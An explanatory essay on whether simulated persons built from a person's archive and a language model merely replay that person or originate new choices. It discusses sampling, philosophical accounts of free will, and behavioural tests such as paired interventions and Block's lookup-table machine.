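# Does a simulated person repeat the past or originate something new? Behavioural tests and their limits

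## What is a model of a person, and what would count as replay?

A person model is a computer program that answers or acts as one particular person would. Developers build it from an archive of the person's words and choices, such as letters, messages, interviews, recordings or survey answers. Most current person models run on a large language model, a program trained on text by very many people to predict which words come next. Companies and researchers offer or propose person models to answer mail, stand in for survey respondents, predict which treatment a patient would want, and let bereaved people talk with a simulation of someone who has died.

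These programs differ from the more familiar assistant that adapts to its user. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) calls that kind of assistant "personalized" and reserves "personal" for an agent that replicates the person's voice and reasoning. Only a personal agent is a person model. Its accuracy alone does not settle whether it only returns what the person said or would probably have said, or whether a strategy, a value or a choice can begin with the simulated person.

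### Kinds of person model

The most rigid person models produce no new sentences. In the early 1990s, visitors to the Nixon presidential library could pick a question from a fixed list and watch a recording of Nixon answering it. New Dimensions in Testimony, a University of Southern California project, let people ask anything instead. Its first subject was Pinchas Gutter, a Holocaust survivor who recorded answers to a long scripted interview. *Ethics for a Combined Human-Machine Dialogue Agent* (Artstein and Silver, 2016) describes how speech recognition turns the visitor's question into text and a statistical classifier ranks all the recorded clips as possible replies. The software usually plays the top clip, but if that clip's score falls below a threshold, it plays a filler such as "please repeat that". About 64% of questions got a fitting direct answer, 20% got a filler, and 16% got an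 error.

Artstein and Silver write that the system "cannot forge a new utterance", but a genuine recording can still mislead. When one tester asked how Gutter found food in the Warsaw ghetto, the software played a clip, recorded in answer to something else, in which he recalled going into shops as if he were a Christian boy. A historian who was watching pointed out that the clip was about Warsaw before the ghetto walls went up.

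A base model with a persona is far more flexible. The base model is a general language model, and the persona is a description or record of the person that the developer puts in the prompt, the text the model has to continue. Wellyanto and colleagues cite one team that used two hours of interview transcript as the persona and another that used the answers to a 500-question survey. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare a base model to an author who can write many characters. To predict text by all sorts of people, the model had to learn how they talk, what they want and how they decide, and the prompt makes some characters more likely than others. A real individual is harder to simulate than a stock character or a typical member of some population. *AI YOU Town* (2026) distinguishes real individuals by change over time, because their preferences evolve while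 the other two kinds of persona treat traits as largely fixed.

Developers can also fine-tune the base model by training it further on the archive, which shifts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, toward that person's way of writing. A common alternative is retrieval, where software searches the archive for passages relevant to each question and adds them to the prompt. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on one volunteer's 72,652 private messages, which span about ten years. Fine-tuning worked better for everyday chat, where tone and brevity matter, while retrieval and a related memory system worked better for questions about opinions and preferences. When the researchers asked about films, the fine-tuned model gave a short reply in the right style ("mysteries and sci-fi"), while the retrieval version named *The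 Lord of the Rings* but sounded less like a particular person. A model can therefore sound like a person without reproducing that person's views, or the reverse, and a test that rewards one can miss the lack of the other.

The most flexible design adds a memory that the system itself updates. *Dreams*, from the AI company Anthropic, does this for software agents in general, not person models in particular. A language model reads an existing memory store and up to 100 transcripts of past sessions, then writes a new store, merging duplicates and replacing stale or contradicted entries with the latest value. The developer can attach the new store to later sessions or discard it. A person model with such a memory could start from the archive and drift away from it.

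### How a language model answers in character

Ines is an invented person, a retired bus driver whose archive is twenty years of email to her family, in which she repeatedly turns down requests for loans. Her nephew Tomas asks the person model for money to buy a car. The software combines the persona, perhaps some retrieved emails, and Tomas's question into a single text. The language model assigns a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The archive affects the answer only by making some continuations more likely than others, so "No" is more likely after Ines's emails than after a generous person's.

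How far the draw can stray from the likeliest token depends on a setting called temperature, written τ. If token *i* has score *u*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*u*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ/τ)

A low τ stretches the gaps between scores and concentrates the probability on the favourite, while a high τ flattens everything out. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through the phrase "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four words, whose scores are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5:

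| Next word | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Always taking the most probable word, known as greedy decoding, gives the same text every time for the same model and prompt, but that text tends to be generic and repetitive. Sampling gives livelier prose, but the same person model can then answer the same question in several ways purely by chance. A surprising answer from "Ines" may result from an improbable word that was drawn early and shaped the rest of the sentence. An outside tester cannot always remove this source of variation. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record that version 1.0 of its Python library, released in August, dropped the temperature setting.

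Whether a simulated person retains anything from a conversation depends on the system's design. Jurafsky and Martin explain that prompting changes the context and the activity inside the network, but not the weights. During a conversation, the model continues from all the text so far (up to a length limit), so "Ines" can concede a point in the fifth minute and stick to it in the tenth. Once the conversation ends, a model with only a persona starts again from the same prompt, and a fine-tuned model starts again from the same altered weights until somebody retrains it. The concession can last until next week only if the system stores something from the conversation and puts it back into later prompts, and even then the weights usually stay the same.

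### Grades of replay

Replay is output that repeats the archive or gives the answer that the archive makes most probable. It shades gradually into other kinds of output, as the example of Ines can show.

The clearest case of replay is verbatim repetition, which is the only thing a system that selects recorded clips can do. In 2014 Ines wrote to her daughter, "Never lend what you'll need back." Someone asks the model of Ines for advice about loans, and it replies with that sentence.

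The next case is the most probable answer. The archive doesn't mention Tomas or a car, but Ines refused every comparable request, and the model generates a refusal in her style. The wording is new, but the decision repeats her earlier ones, and anyone who had read her email carefully could have predicted it.

Recombination is harder to classify. The model declines to lend, and proposes that Ines and Tomas buy the car together and share it on a written rota. Ines once bought a sewing machine jointly with her sister, and another winter she drew up a rota for clearing snow, but she never combined the two ideas. The proposal isn't necessarily replay, since much human ingenuity also rearranges familiar parts. But the base model has learned from many other families' arrangements, and the whole plan may come from them rather than from "Ines".

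Finally, a model may revise a view and act on the revision later. Tomas tells the model that after an earlier refusal he borrowed from a high-interest lender and lost his flat. The model gives up its rule that refusing is always kinder, and explains why. A month later a friend asks for help with the rent, and the model offers a loan, though nobody has mentioned Tomas. When a cousin then wants money for a holiday, it refuses, because the reason that changed its mind does not apply. Agreeing with Tomas would have been easy, so the evidence of revision is in the two later decisions. A model that starts afresh with every conversation cannot provide that evidence.

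What one might call new origin requires more than revision. It is a choice or value that the archive and the situation do not make probable, that comes from the model's own processing of reasons, and that shapes what the model does later. Suppose Ines's emails showed her giving way whenever a relative told her a sad enough story. The change of mind would then be the most probable answer, so it would not count as new origin.

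An output can also be absent from the archive without being new. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, point out that where personal data run out, a person model may fall back on the general knowledge in its base model. Their example is the philosopher Derek Parfit, a keen photographer who made many trips to photograph Venice. A model of Parfit might correctly infer that he liked taking photographs from the fact that many people of his background do, without drawing on those trips, and its answer would then be a replay of other people.

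### What a test might look for

Three things can look like originality in a person model, and they need not occur together. A new strategy is a new way to reach an existing goal. For example, the shared car serves Ines's settled wish to help family without lending. A revised value changes the goal itself, as when Ines comes to care more about keeping a relative away from a ruinous lender than about keeping her savings intact. This change may not affect her behaviour until she faces a case where the old and new values conflict. An unforeseen choice is one that informed observers did not predict, so whether a choice counts as unforeseen depends partly on the observers. Random sampling at high temperature can produce such a choice with no strategy or value behind it.

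"Counterfactual generativity" is a convenient label for the broader capacity to give new and fitting responses in situations that the real person never met and the archive doesn't contain. A counterfactual is what would have happened had some condition been different. The label is not an established technical term and has no standard test. It is also distinct from "counterfactual generation", which Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2025) use in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* for working out what text a language model would have produced had someone altered its internal workings.

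### Digital twins and generative ghosts

Many developers and some academics call person models "digital twins". The term comes from engineering, where a digital twin is a virtual model of a physical system, continuously updated with data from that system. By that standard, a car dashboard fed by live sensors is a digital twin, but a static three-dimensional model of the car is not, however precise it is. Annoni and colleagues argue that the name overstates what person models do, and they consider three things it could mean. The least demanding is that people who know the person find the outputs plausibly theirs. A more demanding meaning requires the model to draw on the information that made up the person's life and act as one coherent agent at work, at home and among friends. The most demanding also requires conscious experience resembling the person's own. They judge that current systems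 fail all three. Archives record only a small part of a life, language models produce fluent falsehoods, and a trained model stays fixed while the person it represents kept changing.

Annoni and colleagues discuss another objection to the name, from Voinea and co-authors, who prefer "AI SIM", for simulated mind, because "twin" suggests a closely related but separate individual when the aim is to simulate this very person. Shanahan and co-authors describe language models as playing roles, which implies nothing about identity. The frozen-snapshot objection is weaker against a system with an updating memory, but updating does not make the metaphor accurate. The memory can fill up with the model's own conversations while the living person has different ones, so the two may grow apart. On any of these readings, a twin succeeds by resembling its original, so a model that replayed Ines flawlessly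 could fully meet the first standard without originating anything.

Morris and Brubaker (2024), in *Generative Ghosts*, focus on what a model of a person can produce rather than how closely it resembles the person. They define a generative ghost as an AI agent that represents a dead person and can generate new content in character, such as comments on events after the death. They contrast it with simpler memorial chatbots such as "Fredbot", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil made from his late father's papers and which answers only in exact quotations. A ghost may be static, keeping the interests and skills the person had at death, or evolving, so that it could eventually differ substantially from the person. They call the equivalent agent acting for a living person a "generative clone". Generating new content is a weak test, however, because any language model that samples its words will write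 sentences its subject never wrote. A static ghost could discuss new events for years without going beyond the second grade of replay, though an evolving ghost might go further.

### Who needs the distinction

Survey researchers who use person models in place of respondents want the most probable answer and treat an original opinion as an error. Studies disagree about how well current models supply that answer.

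Whether replay is enough for someone who delegates decisions to a replica depends on the decision. Morris and Brubaker imagine a busy professional whose clone answers her low-priority email. Replay is enough for that, but it may not be enough for a choice about a medical treatment that did not exist when she wrote the archived messages. She would also want to know whether the clone can revise her values without her knowledge.

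Bereaved users may not be asking a simulated person either to repeat the past or to originate something new. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), 16 people chatted with simulations of someone they had lost. A human operator relayed lightly edited replies from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Participants cared more about emotional resonance than factual accuracy, so their sense of having met the person again is poor evidence about where the replies came from.

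The distinction matters most to people who hope to survive as a person model, including advocates of "sideloading", the attempt to reconstruct a person in software from a detailed record of their life. A model that only replays would not be enough for them, even if every answer were accurate, because the person they hope to continue would have kept changing.

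## When does a choice begin with the agent rather than with its past?

Doubts about whether a machine can originate anything are older than the electronic computer. The best-known statement is in Ada Lovelace's *Notes by the Translator* (1843), which accompanied her translation of an article on Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that had not yet been built. In Note G, which the notebook *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints in full, she warned readers not to exaggerate the engine's powers. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". But she expected it to influence science indirectly, because arranging formulae for the engine would help mathematicians see their subject in a new way.

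In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) agreed that Lovelace had no evidence of machines that could think for themselves, but pointed out that this did not prove such machines impossible. He then considered two variants of her objection. The first is that a machine can never do anything "really new". Turing doubted that people could meet that standard, since nobody can be certain that their original work did not grow from what they were taught. The second is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing answered that machines often surprised him, usually because he had guessed at a result instead of working it out. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next reply from the earlier ones.

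Turing expected critics to say that such surprises came from his own mind and were no credit to the machine. His more constructive reply was about learning. He suggested that most minds respond to a new idea as a small atomic pile responds to a stray neutron, with a disturbance that soon dies away, but that in a few minds one idea sets off others until a whole theory results. He asked whether a machine could develop ideas in this second way, and proposed starting with a program like a child's mind and educating it. He admitted that the analogy was not an argument, and he had managed to teach one such machine only a few things.

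Computer programs have since found proofs that nobody knew how to instruct them to find. But a program's ability to learn does not settle where its results originate, because a critic can reply that education only moves the source from the programmer to the teacher. A person model's teachers include everyone whose text trained the base model, as well as the person who left the archive.

### What fixes a program's output

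The objection becomes sharper once we list everything that determines a person model's answer. The software runs fixed code on fixed weights and a given prompt. The random draws that select each token usually come from a pseudo-random number generator, which computes a random-looking sequence from a starting number called the seed. If the code, weights, prompt, seed and arithmetic are all the same, the model produces the same text every time.

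When the model of Ines, the retired bus driver, offers to lend a friend money for the rent, the offer follows from twenty years of email, the text used to train the base model, the stored story of Tomas's eviction, the friend's request and the random seed. None of these began with the simulated Ines, so on a strict reading nothing she does originates with her. The same is true of every other program.

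The living Ines may be no better off. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the state of the world before her birth already fixed every loan she would refuse. Chance does not obviously help her either. *A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) recounts how thinkers from Epicurus onward tried to make room for freedom by adding randomness to the motion of atoms. In the 1920s and 1930s, the physicists Arthur Eddington and Arthur Compton hoped that quantum mechanics would supply this randomness, and Compton imagined an amplifier that would magnify tiny quantum fluctuations enough to affect the brain. But people usually toss a coin when they cannot decide for themselves, and then the coin settles the matter. Eddington and Compton later retreated from their quantum proposals.

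If this argument rules out the simulated Ines as the origin of her choices, it also rules out the living Ines, unless people have a power to choose that is neither determined nor random. Some philosophers think people have this power. Others deny that a choice requires it to begin with the agent, and try to explain the choice's origin through the agent's reasons or the limits of prediction.

### The strict account: no earlier cause fixes the choice

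Immanuel Kant thought that a choice begins with the agent only if the agent has spontaneity. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he described this as the power to begin a state, and the series of events that follows, without an earlier cause that determines it. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he wrote that if a person were free merely because her actions came from her own thoughts and desires, she would have only the freedom of a turnspit, a clockwork roasting device that moves by itself once somebody has wound it. A person model that runs on its archive closely resembles the turnspit.

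The American philosopher Robert Kane gave the strict account a modern form, which he called ultimate responsibility. If a person's character and motives were sufficient to produce her choice, she is ultimately responsible for it only if she is at least partly responsible for that character and those motives. The same condition applies to the earlier choices that formed her character, and to stop the regress Kane held that some of those choices had no sufficient cause. His standard example is a businesswoman who sees an assault on her way to an important meeting. She wants both to help and to get to the meeting, and nothing settles in advance which effort will succeed. Kane argued that the outcome is still not a mere accident, because she was trying to bring about each option for her own reasons and would endorse either as hers.

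Critics of Kane reply that if everything about the woman up to the moment of choice is compatible with both outcomes, luck decides between them. The dispute remains open, but the strict account identifies what a person model may lack. Its developers and its subject formed its character, and it may never have helped to form itself.

### The middle account: the agent's own reasons make the difference

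Compatibilists think people can have free will even if determinism is true. Many of them look at how an agent produced a choice rather than whether anything caused it. On one such view, reasons-responsiveness, a choice belongs to an agent if the process that produced it would have produced a different one given good enough reasons. A compulsive gambler's bets fail this condition if he would keep betting whatever anyone told him.

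List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, offers a related account and applies it to software. He argues that a system with free will must have intentional agency, meaning that it pursues goals based on states that work as beliefs and desires. It must also have alternative possibilities to choose from and causal control over what it does.

Causal control means that the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to the action. List states this as two counterfactuals: the agent would not perform the action without the mental state, and would perform it in other similar circumstances if the mental state were the same. Suppose the model of Ines offers the rent money because it represents that refusing would probably drive the friend to a ruinous lender. If that representation is the difference-making cause, the model would refuse without it, and would also lend to a neighbour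 in the same danger.

The requirement of alternatives looks harder for a deterministic program to meet. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. The exact state of every logic gate in a computer may allow only one next step. A description at the level of agency, in terms of beliefs and goals, leaves out most of that detail, so many different gate-level states fit it. If some of those states lead to a loan and others to a refusal, both options are open at the level of agency.

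This reply needs a limit on what counts as an agent, because anyone can say that a thermostat "believes" the room is cold and "wants" it warmer, or that a chess computer "chooses" the best move. List excludes both because a mechanical explanation works just as well for them. It is less settled how much better the agential explanation has to be. List's first version required it to be indispensable for explaining the system, while the 2025 revision requires only good explanatory reasons to adopt it.

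List also considers an objection from Sven Nyholm, who regards such machines as partners in a collaboration that humans initiate and supervise. Many language models do nothing until somebody prompts them. List compares a system between prompts to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant, and attributes free will to it only while it is making choices.

List's conditions don't require a choice to be new. He never orders alcohol in restaurants, and he insists that the choice is still his even though his friends can predict it. By the same standard, the model of Ines could refuse Tomas freely even though the refusal is a replay.

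### Do agents built on language models already qualify?

Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, argues that some systems already meet conditions like List's. He considers agents that combine a language model with a memory, a planning unit and a unit that carries out the plans. These agents set their own goals, break them into steps and use feedback to adjust tactics that are failing. His examples are Voyager, which explores the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. Martela contends that nobody can make sense of their behaviour without assuming that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. He calls this functional free will, but does not infer from it that the agents are conscious or that their intentions interrupt the physical chain of causes.

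*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that List's framework fails to separate functional autonomy from free will, and that Kane's problem of origination shows why the difference matters. A system can pursue goals flexibly even when all of its goals came from somebody else. This objection applies equally to Martela, whose own comments give it some support. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he warns that developers who instruct an AI to behave in a certain way pass on their own moral convictions to it.

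The same critique of List cites experiments in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they assumed the robots were conscious. List treats consciousness and free will as separate, and the experiments do not refute him, because they measure when people are willing to use the term "free will". They do suggest that a judge in a behavioural test might decline to call a person model's action a "choice" for reasons unrelated to its behaviour.

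Other critics doubt that language-model systems are agents at all. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, proposes calling a system an agent only if things can be "up to" it. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) comes closer to Martela's view on the simulated characters that Park and colleagues built in 2023. These characters plan from their motives and past experiences, and their actions become part of the history that shapes later plans, so they may count as genuine agents within the closed simulation. But they sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or only part of one, and they embellished what they knew with general knowledge from the language model. In a person model, such embellishment could easily be mistaken for a new idea.

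### Agents as systems that would adapt

List and Martela both ask whether a system is best explained as an agent, but people can disagree about what counts as best. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) replaces that judgement with an experiment. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

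Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the chosen direction only with probability *p* and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* and on the left otherwise. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it moves right and the cheese is there, or if it slips left and the cheese is there instead:

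P(cheese | choose right) = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

Kenton and colleagues start with *p* = 0.75 and *q* = 0.9, then move the cheese by changing *q* to 0.1. The table adds two rows for ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way.

| *p* | *q* | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
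| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

An experimenter who only watches the mouse go right under the first set of conditions cannot tell whether it wants the cheese or always turns right. To find out, the experimenter has to change *p* or *q*, let the mouse learn about the change (for example, over repeated trials), and see whether its rule changes too. If it does, the mouse is following the cheese, and the experimenter has also learned something about its goal.

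Under this definition, Kenton and colleagues say, a policy learned through reinforcement learning, which trains a system with rewards, is generally not an agent once its developers freeze it, because it would keep doing what used to work even if the world changed. The training process does count as an agent, because training in a changed world would have produced a different policy. Similarly, a thermostat counts as an agent only when considered together with its designers. They conclude that much of the goal-directedness of simple agents often comes from the process that created them.

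Most person models also have frozen weights, but their case is less clear because a language model can take in new facts through its prompt. If a tester tells the model of Ines that a cash loan would disqualify the friend from a housing grant, the model may switch from lending to offering a spare room. This could be an agent learning how its actions affect the world, or a fixed rule, set in training, that maps prompts to answers and already covered this case. Either way, the tester has found that the offer depends on its consequences. But the mouse adapts too, and anyone who knows where the cheese is can predict what it will do, so adapting is not enough to count as originating something new.

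### The thin account: an informed observer could not predict the choice

Turing's sixteen-figure program suggests a much simpler standard, under which a choice originates with a system if a well-informed observer could not have predicted it. Lloyd supports this idea mathematically by showing that no general method can predict what every decision-making system will do, even if all the systems are deterministic.

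His proof for decisions under a time limit works by contradiction. Suppose a program could always forecast, within the time limit, whether any given decider will answer yes or no. Someone could then build a contrary decider that takes a decider's description, uses the forecaster to predict what that decider would answer when given its own description, and gives the opposite answer. The forecaster is supposed to cover the contrary decider too, but when the contrary decider is given its own description, it gives the opposite of the answer forecast for it. The forecaster must therefore sometimes be wrong or take longer than the decider takes to decide.

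Lloyd uses this result to explain why people feel free. A decider usually cannot find out what it will decide by any method quicker than deciding. From this he derives a "Turing test for free will", which consists of four questions that a system asks itself:

1. Am I a decider, meaning something that takes in information, processes it and issues a decision?
2. Do I decide by recursive reasoning, meaning a process that a computer could in principle simulate?
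3. Can I model and simulate, at least partially, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

A system that truthfully answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe that it has free will. A thermostat fails because it cannot model itself, while Lloyd thinks a computer's operating system seems to meet the criteria. He does not offer the test as proof that a system is free, and he notes that a simple automaton wired to answer "yes, yes, yes, no" would pass by cheating. The test is therefore of little use for examining a person model from outside. A language model could give the right four answers because its training data includes discussions of free will, and those answers would not be evidence of how it makes decisions.

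The theorem also does not rule out predicting most individual decisions, since a method that sometimes fails may still succeed nearly always. Lloyd gives his own lunches as an example. For years he studied the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe and felt that anything was possible, but he ordered the same half plate of chile rellenos every time, as his wife knew he would.

A person model is even more predictable than Lloyd was. Anyone who has its code, weights, prompt and seed can run a second copy and see what it will choose. This takes about as much computation as the original decision, as Lloyd's result suggests, but the forecast is perfect. If a "well-informed" observer has access to all of this, no deterministic person model ever originates anything. If the observer has only read the archive and knows the situation, many outputs will count as origins, including the digits from Turing's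 program and many accidents of sampling. The thin account therefore depends heavily on how much the observer is allowed to know.

### Whose choice would it be?

All of these accounts assume that there is someone or something the choice could belong to. A conversation with the model of Ines involves a base model, the software around it, a user, and the character who seems to be speaking. Philosophers disagree about whether that character is more than an impression in the user's mind.

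In a 2025 manuscript, Jonathan Birch argues that a chatbot user is not talking to the same partner throughout a conversation. *What's it like to be a chat?* (Keeling and Street, 2026) quotes the manuscript at length and calls his position illusionism about characters. Birch points out that each step of a conversation is a separate processing event. A company may handle one step in a data centre in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas, and only the written record connects them. He compares this to a patient who sees a different doctor at every appointment. Even if each doctor received a full transcript of the previous visits, nobody would conclude that the patient had seen the same doctor throughout.

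Keeling and Street reply that the comparison fails when the data centres run identical copies of one model. A second doctor with the same memories and dispositions as the first would plausibly continue the first doctor's mental life. They concede that this answer does not cover conversations that pass between different models. For those, they make the more ambitious argument that the model and the user create a character together, each keeping track of what it believes and wants, and that the character was never inside the model.

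Keeling and Street use the analogy of a game of *Dungeons & Dragons* in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Roberta is kind, so Callum would predict the queen's actions badly if he relied on Roberta's own personality, and predicting them from the state of her neurons is hopeless. He has to reason about what the queen wants. Keeling and Street follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating a pattern as real if efficient prediction requires it, and they conclude that the queen has a mind of her own. If Roberta left halfway through and a language model took over with a transcript of the game, the queen would carry on.

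One worry is that this argument implies that far too many things have minds. Readers use Frodo Baggins's beliefs to predict what he will do, and the castaway in the film *Cast Away* treats a volleyball called Wilson as a friend. Keeling and Street answer that Frodo's story is already fixed and he cannot respond to the reader, while the castaway supplies Wilson's side of every conversation. A character in a chat, however, can refuse a request or take the story somewhere the user did not foresee. The reply deals well with Wilson, but the wider argument still assumes that anything usefully predictable as a mind has one. Keeling and Street do not defend that premise, and they take no position on whether characters are conscious.

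If Birch is right, the simulated Ines's change of mind about lending belongs to the software or to nobody, and "she revised her values" is only a convenient way of speaking. If Keeling and Street are right, the change can belong to her, but she exists partly through the user, Tomas. His expectations help to keep her in character, and his reaction to each answer influences the next, so some of what looks like her new idea may be his.

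### What behaviour can show under each account

On the strict account, a behavioural test cannot show whether a choice began with the agent. If a developer replaced the pseudo-random number generator in the model of Ines with a device that measures quantum events, the model's choices would no longer follow from earlier causes, but no interviewer could tell the two versions apart. Kant accepted a similar consequence for people. He wrote that with enough insight into a man's character and circumstances, one could calculate his future conduct as certainly as an eclipse, and the man would still be free.

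A tester can do much more with the middle account, because dependence on reasons shows up in behaviour. The tester can remove the danger of the ruinous lender from the friend's story and check whether the offer of a loan disappears, then put the danger into a story about a neighbour and check whether the offer returns. Irrelevant changes, such as giving the friend a different name, should make no difference. A consistent pattern is evidence that the choice depends on the reason. The reason may still come from the archive or from the base model's knowledge of other people, so the tester also needs to know what each source would have produced without that reason.

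Under the thin account, the tester gives the archive and the new situation to well-informed forecasters, records their predictions before the model answers, and counts how often they are wrong. This measures only how unpredictable the model is. If the model decided every loan by a fair coin toss, the forecasters would be right only half the time, however well they knew Ines.

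## Can changed questions expose a recording?

In a paired test, the same model faces two situations that differ in one relevant respect, and its response should change to match. A tester might take the ruinous lender out of the friend's story, for example by having the friend's landlord agree to wait for the rent, and see whether the offer of a loan disappears.

A recording fails this test because it plays the same words, "Never lend what you'll need back", whatever the landlord does. The software that selects clips of Pinchas Gutter's testimony does slightly better, since a different question can bring up a different clip. But its answers can reflect a difference between two questions only if Gutter recorded something relevant to that difference.

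The tester should start both versions from the same saved state, so that nothing carries over between them, and should run each version several times. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) uses the term "counterfactual fork" for this kind of procedure, in which the experimenter freezes a digital state, changes one declared factor and lets events run on. Something else may change along with the declared factor, so a fork alone doesn't prove that the factor caused the difference. For example, taking the lender out of the friend's message also makes the message less frightening, and the model may be reacting to the tone. A third version would help, in which the friend is just as frightened, but of something a loan can't fix, such as the result of a medical scan.

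### Interventions on simple agents

Researchers at the AI company DeepMind tried such changes on small agents that move around worlds made of square tiles. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) trained two agents to find a reward pill at one end of a T-shaped maze. Agent A trained only in mazes where the pill was on the left when the floor was sand and on the right when it was grass. Agent B trained with all four combinations of floor and pill position.

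When the researchers tested both agents in mazes of the kind A knew, the two looked the same. If the pill was on the left, each went left with probability 0.996. The researchers then switched the pill's position at random without changing the floor. B still went to the pill, but A found it only about half the time, because it was following the floor. The calculation is

*P*(left | do(pill left)) = Σ *P*(left | floor, pill left) × *P*(floor)

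where the sum runs over the two floors and "do" marks a condition that the experimenter imposes instead of waiting for it to occur. For an agent that goes entirely by the floor, the first factor is 1 on sand and 0 on grass. Each floor occurs half the time, so the result is 0.5, close to the 0.536 that the researchers measured. As with Kenton and colleagues' mouse, watching the agent succeed was not enough to find out what it was following.

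An archive can contain the same trap. Suppose the few relatives Ines helped were all in serious trouble and all happened to call her "Auntie". A person model could learn to be generous to anyone who says "Auntie", and on questions drawn from the archive it would seem to respond to need. To find out which it learned, the tester has to invent a stranger in trouble and a nephew who says "Auntie" but needs no help.

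Déletang and colleagues also tested whether an agent remembers something or only seems to. A tile at the start of a corridor showed which way to turn at the far end. One agent had an internal memory and the other had none, yet both turned the correct way more than 97% of the time. The agent without a memory walked along the wall on the correct side, so its position served as a reminder. When the researchers pushed each agent across to the opposite wall, the one with a memory still reached the correct end 99.6% of the time, while the other almost always went the wrong way. In a conversation, the user's messages can serve as the reminder. "Ines" may stick to a concession only because Tomas keeps alluding to it, so the tester should remove the allusions and ask again.

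Another of their experiments bears on whether an idea came from "Ines" or from Tomas. Two agents, one red and one blue, step left or right at the same time. One chooses at random and the other usually matches it, but an observer can't tell which is the leader, however long they watch. The researchers forced the red agent to go left. When the blue agent went right anyway, the probability that blue was the leader rose from 0.5 to 0.82. A tester can do something similar by scripting Tomas's side of the conversation. If he pushes for a cash loan every time and "Ines" still proposes sharing a car, the idea is less likely to be his.

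### Counterfactuals that nobody can rerun

These experiments need a system the tester can reset. Déletang and colleagues also considered an agent that an analyst has seen act only once. The agent starts outside two rooms, each containing a red pill and a green pill. One gate opens at random, and the agent goes in and takes the red pill. The analyst wants to know which pill it would have taken if the other gate had opened.

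To answer without rerunning the episode, the researchers trained one agent to want red pills and another to want green ones, and assumed that the unknown agent was equally likely to be of either type. Once it has taken a red pill, the probability that it is a red-lover is 0.996. A red-lover takes red with the same probability, and a green-lover does so with probability 0.004, so the chance of red behind the other gate is

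0.996 × 0.996 + 0.004 × 0.004 ≈ 0.992

This figure depends on the population the researchers chose. If some agents preferred red in one room and green in the other, the forecast would be much less certain. Déletang and colleagues conclude that nobody can make meaningful counterfactual claims about a particular agent without prior knowledge of a reference population of similar agents.

For a person model, this limit mainly affects comparisons with the real person. A tester can restart the model and ask it a changed question, but can't rerun the afternoon on which the living Ines refused her nephew. Any claim about what she would have done had he been in danger therefore has to rely on evidence from people like her. This method is poorly suited to cases where a person originates something new. A prediction based on people who kept to their habits will be that Ines would have kept to hers, with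 almost no probability given to the possibility that she might have changed her mind that day.

### A table with every answer

Passing many paired tests does not show that a system reasons. The philosopher Ned Block made this point with an imaginary machine built to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. His paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) imagines programmers who write down every conversation that can be typed in an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly. They might make the replies convincing by answering as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three lines,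 and so on.

This machine is in effect a person model of Aunt Bertha, and it only replays what its programmers wrote. Yet it handles changed questions perfectly. If the judge mentions a patient landlord instead of a ruinous lender, the machine follows a different branch, where the programmers have already stored a suitable reply. Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its answers belongs to the programmers.

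The obstacle to building such a machine is its size. Suppose the judge has only ten possible remarks at each turn and the machine stores one reply to each. There are 10 possible conversations after one turn, 100 after two and 10¹⁰⁰ after a hundred, and each needs its own final entry. That is far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, which contains roughly 10⁸⁰. Real conversation offers far more than ten options at each turn. Block discusses a rough figure of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, which would give 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings of a hundred sentences.

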